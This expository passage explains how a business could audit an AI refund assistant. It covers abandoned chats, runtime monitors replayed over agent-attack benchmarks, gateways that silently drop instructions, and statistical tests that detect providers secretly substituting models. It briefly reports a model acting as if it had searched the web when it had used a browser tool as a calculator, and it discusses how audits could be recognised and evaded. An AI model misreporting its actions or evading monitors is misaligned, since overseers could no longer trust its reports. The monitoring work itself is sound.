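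Customers who leave a chat can differ greatly from those who stay. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) found this in chats with human agents. At one American telecommunications company, 5.1% of customers closed the chat while queueing. Another 24.4% wrote a message in the queue but nothing after an agent joined. Timestamps could not show whether these customers had left or had read the answer without replying. A classifier applied to the conversation text estimated that about half had left. Counting them raised the abandonment rate to 17.7% and the average wait of customers who gave up from 7.3 to 15.9 minutes, so the company's own figures had left out many of the customers it served worst.

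Across 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations were ambiguous in this way. These percentages do not carry over directly to AI assistants, which usually have no queue, but a customer who stops replying to one is just as hard to interpret. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI system about buying something. In 49 of them, the user sent no relevant message afterwards, and the other 18 gave no explicit outcome. The study rightly does not treat this absence of stated purchases as a purchase rate of zero.

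The retailer can use other records to find out how some cases ended. Its payment system shows whether a customer eventually received the money, but not whether the assistant would have decided by its third reply. The retailer could test that with scripted customers who always wait for the third reply, but the results would apply only to the scripted conversations.

### Details that nobody recorded

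Even a complete conversation may lack a detail needed to check a rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues measured how common this is in public collections of agent runs (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). They replayed the recordings through MonPoly, a temporal monitor that can handle data values and time limits, without rerunning any agent.

AgentDojo contains everyday tasks, such as banking and office work, along with attacks on the agents that perform them. STAC contains 483 attacks built from steps that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains 571 records that people labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

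| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

Kekatos and colleagues found almost no approvals in the recordings: none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six in STAC and two in R-Judge. None of the three had real timestamps. The monitoring software was not the weak point, since MonPoly and three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, all flagged the same 347 attacks on STAC.

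If a log never contains approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs, and a list of forbidden keywords would have done equally well. The detection rate on R-Judge was low for a different reason. Many of its unsafe records contain harmful advice or leaked private information, which rules about types of action cannot recognise.

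Extra detail reduced false flags when the log contained it. When the payment rule flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data, false flags on banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

Kekatos and colleagues propose a record with twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before, the state after, and a trust domain. Several would help the retailer. With the object field, a monitor for rule 1 could check that the order number matches the order the assistant is refunding, so a number for one order would no longer permit refunds for others. The state before the reply could show whether a request was valid at that moment, which rule 3 depends on. A deadline set in minutes instead of replies would need the time field.

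Adding a field for user approval does not ensure that anyone can fill it. AgentDojo's users send one message and then let the agent work, so they cannot approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, users send about seven messages per conversation. Kekatos and colleagues found that in 52.5% of its 1,980 recordings, users gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. τ-bench has no approval tool either, so users gave that permission in ordinary sentences, and a retailer with similar conversations would still need a labeller to find it.

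Untrusted text in a trace can also mislead a monitor, so a complete record is not necessarily a reliable one.

### What reaches the model

The messages in the retailer's log may differ from the text the model read. A provider can add its own instructions, information from memory and the results of tools that run on its servers. The retailer may also reach the provider through a gateway, a program that passes requests to several providers and translates between their formats.

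Even a developer can find it hard to reproduce these surroundings. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test environment and the real service. For these forecasts, an accurate environment mattered more than an accurate mix of requests. With perfectly matched environments, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

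In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested programs that translate requests between API formats. They converted each request and its translation into a common form, then compared details such as who wrote each message, which tool result belonged to which call, and whether a tool reported an error. In 127 of 685 completed translations (18.5%), the translated request passed format checks but had silently lost or changed information about prompts, roles or tools that the target format could have carried.

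The test requests were artificial, so 18.5% is not an estimate for everyday traffic. In a small set of valid requests recorded from coding agents, the figure was 4 out of 98. In a separate test, the checker found 76% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of acceptable changes.

Some of the lost details had large effects. One translator dropped the flag that marks a tool call as failed. Two Gemini models each behaved as instructed in all 30 trials with the flag and in none without it. Without the flag, a refund assistant might tell a customer that the money was on its way after the payment system had rejected the transfer. Other changes made no measurable difference, and a test with 100 mathematics problems showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

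Gateways altered requests even more often. Bifrost and new-api changed the information in 187 of 204 translated requests, although 84 of the results failed format checks and might have caused a visible error. Another gateway, Portkey, refused to translate these requests, which at least alerts the customer to the problem. When a request to an Anthropic model failed, Bifrost by default sent it to another provider and returned the answer in Anthropic's format. The change was visible only in the response headers, which a chat log may not include.

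Switching providers can also lose the conversation history. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) compared two ways of handling a failed request. When their gateway sent the whole history to the second provider, the new model used the earlier context in 99.2% of 750 cases. When it sent only the customer's last message, the model almost never did, but the gateway still reported success. The researchers, who work for a gateway company, built the second version to discard the earlier messages, so its result does not show that commercial gateways commonly lose histories. They describe LiteLLM and Portkey as resending the same request.

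*FailureAtlas* (2026) reports a worse fault in a test system, where a proxy mixed parts of other customers' conversations into a request and still reported success. With this fault, the refund assistant might see another customer's order number and confirm a refund. The retailer's log would show a clear violation of rule 1, even though the model had received an order number before confirming.

### Who appears to be at fault

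Where the observer records the traffic can determine whether the model or the gateway appears to be at fault. Suppose the retailer's software adds an instruction during the conversation not to confirm any refund without an order number, the gateway deletes it, and the model confirms such a refund. If the traffic was recorded before it reached the gateway, the model would appear to have ignored the instruction. Liu and colleagues observed a similar deletion, in which a translator silently removed an instruction to stop using a tool. After the removal, a Gemini model that had refused to use the tool in all 11 trials refused in none.

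| Where the recording takes place | What it contains | Who appears to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| On the customer's screen | A confirmation without an order number | The retailer |
| Between the retailer and the gateway | The instruction, then a reply that ignores it | The provider |
| Between the gateway and the provider | A request without the instruction, then a confirmation | The gateway's operator |

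All three recordings are accurate and each shows a breach of rule 1, but they test different systems. In ioco's terms, the implementation is everything beyond the observation point, so a recording on the customer's screen tests the retailer's software, the gateway and the model together. That is the right place to check whether customers are treated properly. To complain to the provider, the retailer needs a recording from the last point before the provider's service.

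In March and April 2026, some users reported that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the reports to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction to keep answers short. None of these changes affected the API, so a company using the same model there with its own settings would have found no fault, while a Claude Code user could easily have blamed the model. Because the changes reached different users at different times, they looked like a general but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first.

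A retailer that runs its own gateway can record the requests on both sides and compare them. If another company hosts the gateway, the retailer can use the method that Liu and colleagues applied to Google's compatibility service, whose internal requests they could not see. They sent conversations in which the right answer depended on one detail, and compared the results with those from Google's native interface. The service passed 10 of 11 tests. It failed the other because it kept only the last of two system messages at the start of a conversation. This method finds only the losses that someone thinks to test for.

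The retailer depends on the provider to disclose what happens to a request past the provider's entry point. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that outsiders with black-box access cannot reliably tell a leaked prompt from a failure of the model's alignment, because they cannot trace where the model's context came from. The paper calls on providers to offer controlled interfaces that reveal enough for an independent investigation without exposing the model's internals. The signed records that Du and colleagues propose would give the retailer some of this information, since each contains the input that reached the provider's program.

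## Does the service stay the same model?

Suppose the retailer has a log of 30,000 refund conversations without a premature confirmation. If one model produced them all, its violation rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If the provider replaced the model after the first 25,000, only the last 5,000 are evidence about the current model, and the upper limit on its violation rate rises to 6 in 10,000.

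Providers typically offer endpoints (addresses where customers send requests) whose names include a fixed model version. A provider can still retrain the model, run it at lower precision or add hidden instructions without changing the name, and a reseller can pass requests to a different, cheaper model. Researchers have developed several tests to detect such changes from outside.

### Comparing two samples of replies

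*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns the question into a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a reference model, then tests whether both samples come from the same probability distribution. The reference model may be a copy of published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

Long replies almost never recur word for word, so counting identical replies would take an enormous sample. Gao and colleagues instead take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. From these counts they estimate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

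distance = (average matches between two reference replies) + (average matches between two service replies) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

Suppose every reply is either "yes" or "no", and the reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the service 60%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service replies with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a reference reply and a service reply with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if both answered "yes" equally often.

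The distance estimated from limited samples is rarely zero, even when nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large it could be by chance alone. The auditor pools the two samples, splits the replies at random into two new groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

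In the paper's simulations, the models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies per snippet. The test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as lower precision and watermarks, meaning that it detected the alteration in about three trials out of four. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

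The distance compares one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words combine. Suppose one assistant replies "refund approved" half the time and "exchange refused" the other half, while another replies "refund refused" and "exchange approved" equally often. Each word is as common in its position for one assistant as for the other, so the distance is zero, although the two assistants make opposite decisions.

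### One reply to each message

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply from the service to each prompt. The test has five steps:

1. Send the service an ordinary message once.
2. Generate 100 replies to the same message with a trusted local copy of the model.
3. Score all 101 replies by how unexpected their tokens are. For each token, find its place in the local model's list of possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and average the logarithms of these places over the reply.
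4. Record the share of local replies that score lower than the service's reply, breaking ties at random.
5. Repeat this for 100 messages and test whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the reference model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among replies sampled from that model, because they all come from the same distribution. If another model wrote the service's replies, their ranks, expressed as shares from 0 to 1, tend to bunch together. For example, they bunch near 1 if the substitute often uses words to which the reference model assigns low probability.

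Zhu and colleagues took their messages from real conversations with ChatGPT. They simulated a provider that answered a share of requests with an altered model, and averaged the detection rate as the share rose from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was between 39% and 64%, higher each time than for the test by Gao and colleagues. For 8-bit versions, it was 13% for one model and 5% for the other two, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test was best at detecting hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, averaging 86% to 90%.

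One commercial service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. Because of this shift, the older test, by Gao and colleagues, flagged the service every time. The rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. After the researchers restored the space, the older test flagged it in 21% of trials.

### Tracking a single token

Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking is far cheaper. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. The auditor then averages each token's log probability over repeated requests, measures how far the averages differ between two periods, and applies a permutation test. A meaningless prompt is enough because retraining a model or lowering its precision usually changes all of its weights, and so shifts its probabilities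 on every prompt.

The researchers compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. The second column below gives the probability that a method finds a larger difference for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Altered model ranked higher | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detected | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
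|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | about 1 in 1,000 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1. Log-probability tracking could even detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month log has about a 19% chance of spanning a change. The rate varied widely between providers. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, while endpoints at Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, changed about twice a year. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers, but two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

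The method works only where the service returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. An alarm also does not show whether the provider changed the model or only the hardware or software that runs it.

### Obscure facts and random numbers

When a service returns only text, an auditor can ask questions that different models answer in recognisably different ways. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models know the common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between attempts. In between are facts on which a model gives the same answer each time, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one.

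The auditor prompts the reference model to propose such facts and keeps those on which its answers are consistent. The auditor then repeats the questions to measure how often the reference model's answers differ from its earlier ones. Finally, the auditor asks the service the same questions and raises an alarm if its answers differ from the reference model's earlier ones significantly more often than the reference model's own answers plausibly could.

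Across 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 trials. In September 2026 Fang and colleagues prepared new questions for 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and again had no false alarms. Checking Astra cost $0.67, the most of any model.

The questions can also reveal changes over time. All 16 models still matched their own earlier answers after seven weeks. By the ninth week, one Qwen model's disagreement rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers reproduced the shift on the official service. After about six months, ten of the 11 endpoints they retested still matched.

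*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that instead prompts the service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain opening digits. A classifier learns these biases from labelled samples and is then run on the strings that the service returns.

Both methods can detect a service that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Fang and colleagues simulated this with recorded answers. After two rounds of questions, their test reached a 95% detection rate once a budget model answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models, or a substitute of the same class answered 22% to 55%. IRIS was tested on 272 pairs of claimed and substitute models, 218 of which differed enough for the method to work. In audits of those 218 pairs using 80 requests, it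 detected the substitution 85% of the time when 30% of replies were substituted, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. When 10% of replies were substituted, it detected the substitution in only 30% of audits. Substitutions that come in long runs are harder to detect, because 80 requests may then contain only a few independent pieces of evidence.

The two methods give very different results for models run at lower precision. Fang and colleagues tested nine endpoints that ran at reduced precision and flagged none. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could tell 4-bit from 16-bit versions of a Qwen model, more easily as the model got larger. They also compared providers selling the same open-weight models and detected differences in 14 of 15 pairs, including some that advertised the same precision. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS themselves, it falsely flagged 4 of 16 unchanged models.

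Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the same model. Fang and colleagues treat differences in precision and serving software as ordinary variations that a test should tolerate, because a false alarm may lead to an honest reseller being accused. Zhang, Zhang and Qin treat low precision as a way to cheat customers. A retailer has to agree with its provider on what counts as the same model before testing, or they may agree on every measurement and still dispute whether the model changed.

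### What researchers found at unofficial resellers

The risk of substitution depends heavily on the seller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to proprietary models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable, and don't document where they send requests. The paper identified 17 of them, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

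They examined three of these services in detail. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its replies to specially written prompts, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's service but about 37% through the resellers.

According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, a low score shows that the endpoint does not reproduce the official model, but an unstable connection or a bad setting could be the cause. A match with a particular other model is evidence of substitution, but not proof. Neither result shows that the operator meant to deceive anyone. The figures cover only three services, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity.

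Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their factual questions. They flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers. Six of the seven flagged endpoints were advertised as Claude models, which were among the most expensive. A retailer that buys directly from the developer avoids the risk that a reseller will substitute a cheaper model, but the developer can still update the model.

### What ordinary traffic could support

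Nearly all these tests are active probing, and so were the benchmarks and identification tests in the study of shadow APIs.

| Method | What the auditor sends | Could customers' messages replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The same prompts, about ten times each | Only messages that many customers send word for word |
| Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary messages, once each | Yes, if the auditor has a reference model |
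| Chauvin and colleagues | The letter "x" | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Questions about obscure facts | No |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Requests for random digits | No |

The rank-based test suits a customer log because the log already contains one reply to each message. The retailer can give the reference model the conversation that preceded a reply, generate 100 alternatives and see where the logged reply ranks among them. The retailer sends nothing extra to the service, so the check remains passive.

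This design also distinguishes a change in the model from a change in what customers ask. If gift returns increase in January, the reference model receives the same gift-return messages as the service. As long as both are the same model, the service's replies are still equally likely to take any rank. However, the reference model must receive everything the service's model received. If the provider adds instructions or remembered facts that the retailer cannot see, the test may raise an alarm even though the model has not changed.

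For an open-weight model, the main cost is hardware. The small models that Zhu and colleagues used run on a single graphics card, but a large one needs a server with several. For a proprietary model, the reference would have to be another hosted endpoint, such as the developer's own service if the retailer buys through a reseller. Generating 100 replies of 30 tokens to each of 100 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens would cost about $34 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens). A daily test would cost about $12,000 a year. Few endpoints would supply the full ranking of tokens, so the retailer would need a score it can compute from the text, such as reply length, and would probably miss more changes.

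A retailer that buys a proprietary model directly from its developer has no independent copy to compare it with, but may still have its own past traffic. Hundreds of customers probably open with exactly the same words, such as "I want a refund". The retailer can collect the assistant's first replies to that message in October and in January and compare them using the method of Gao and colleagues. Every customer in both samples wrote the same thing, so a change in the mix of customers cannot explain a difference. However, the difference could come from a change in the retailer's own instructions, even one as small as an update to the date. The comparison also covers only first replies to a few common messages.

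Tracking a summary score takes much less work, since it needs no reference model and almost nothing beyond labelling. The retailer could record the average reply length, or the share of refusals or handovers, and use an anytime-valid monitor to detect a shift. However, the retailer could easily mistake a change in users for a change in the model.

Suppose the assistant writes an average of 58 words to customers returning their own purchases and 98 words to those returning gifts. If gift returns rise from 5% of all returns in October to 30% in January, the average rises from 60 words to 70, and a monitor may raise an alarm although the model is the same. But if the provider also installs a terser model in January that writes ten words fewer to everyone, the average stays at 60 and the monitor misses the change.

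The retailer can reduce the confusion by tracking gifts and other purchases separately, but customers may also change in ways its categories don't capture. Timing is a clue, since a new model can affect every kind of request within an hour, while customers' habits usually shift over weeks. But a sale or a delivery strike can also change the traffic overnight, and a provider may introduce a new model gradually.

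The retailer can get stronger evidence by randomly assigning each customer to one of two hosted models from different providers. A change in customers should affect both groups, while a change in one model affects only the group using it. The retailer then has to maintain two assistants, and the comparison is imperfect because the models may respond differently to the same new kind of request.

The retailer could also save a large pool of October's messages and send a fresh random batch to the service each month. All the batches come from the same pool, so a lasting shift in the score must come from the service or the labeller. This is also active probing, even though customers wrote the messages. It takes far more data than testing a single token does. The retailer would need about 1,140 valid requests in each of the two batches it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the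 refusal rate from 2% to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Could a provider recognise the test?

A dishonest provider that recognises a test can answer it with the advertised model and give everyone else a cheaper one. This is Zhu and colleagues' main argument for testing with ordinary messages. They object that Gao and colleagues' test relies on an unusual set of prompts, which a provider could detect. Requests for random digits are also conspicuous, as Zhang, Zhang and Qin acknowledge. A message consisting of the letter "x" with a limit of one token is conspicuous too.

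Defenders of chosen prompts have several answers to the objection that a provider could spot test prompts and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues argue that special treatment could create inconsistencies that others notice, and that exposure would harm the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. An auditor can reuse Fang and colleagues' questions in several audits, but can also replace them at any time or reword them as casual questions. In a trial with five models, all four alternative formats caught every substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin suggest putting the request for random digits inside a real task. A provider could still spot these tests, because an account that normally sends only refund requests would stand out if it suddenly asked about boiling points, however natural the wording.

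A provider may also block unusual requests for reasons unrelated to audits. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, and the single-token requests of Chauvin and colleagues stopped working there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own service.

A customer log records ordinary traffic, so the provider has no separate test to recognise. To make the log look right, it has to give the retailer's customers the advertised model, which is what the retailer is paying for. A provider that knows the method might still find a way around it. Zhu and colleagues mention that a provider could use the genuine model only for messages where the substitute's reply would look unusual, but they have not tested their method against this. Verifiable inference also avoids the risk that the provider will recognise a test, but it requires the provider's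 cooperation.

Hiding the test matters less when the retailer suspects the provider of carelessness rather than fraud. A provider that updates its software without telling anyone has no reason to look for tests, so sending the letter "x" would probably reveal the change, at a cost of a few cents a year.

The cheap and discreet methods can also be combined. The retailer could run single-token checks every hour as an early warning, and compare its customer log with a reference model when a check raises an alarm or the retailer doubts the provider's honesty. It would then not have to rely only on a clean result from the single-token checks, which are conspicuous.

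### A matching model can break the rules, and a changed one can follow them

All these tests check whether the service behaves like a reference model (identity), not whether it follows a written specification (conformance). For example, Fang and colleagues' test counts a wrong answer as a match whenever the reference model gives the same wrong answer. If the reference model confirms one refund in a hundred too early, a perfect copy does too, and it still passes every identity test.

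Evidence that the service runs the reference model can still help show that it follows the specification, if someone has already measured the reference model's violation rate on similar traffic. The retailer can then apply that rate to the service, but only as precisely as the identity test allows. Suppose the reference model never breaks rule 1, and the provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute that breaks it once in 100 conversations. The service then breaks the rule once in 1,000 conversations, which is ten times the rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 10,000. In most audits of 80 requests, IRIS would miss a substitution of this size.

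Gao and colleagues describe a version of their test that comes closer to testing conformance. The auditor runs every reply through an automatic check and compares the pass rates of the two sources, instead of counting matching tokens. For the refund assistant, the check could test whether the reply confirms a refund too early. This ignores harmless differences in wording and missing spaces. But the test still only compares the two models, so it finds no difference if both break the rule in 5% of conversations, and it may flag an improvement if the new model breaks the rule less often.

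A changed model may conform just as well as the old one, or better. Suppose the provider replaces a model that refuses 1.9% of valid requests with one that refuses 1%. An identity test should detect the replacement, yet both models satisfy rule 3. Fang and colleagues also replaced models with more expensive ones, and their test flagged 72 of the 85 upgrades.

After an alarm, the retailer should therefore stop pooling conversations from before and after the change and start a new count for each rule. The alarm does not show that the assistant has broken any rule. Until the new log has enough conversations, the retailer can complain about the change itself only if its contract promises a particular model version as well as the three rules.
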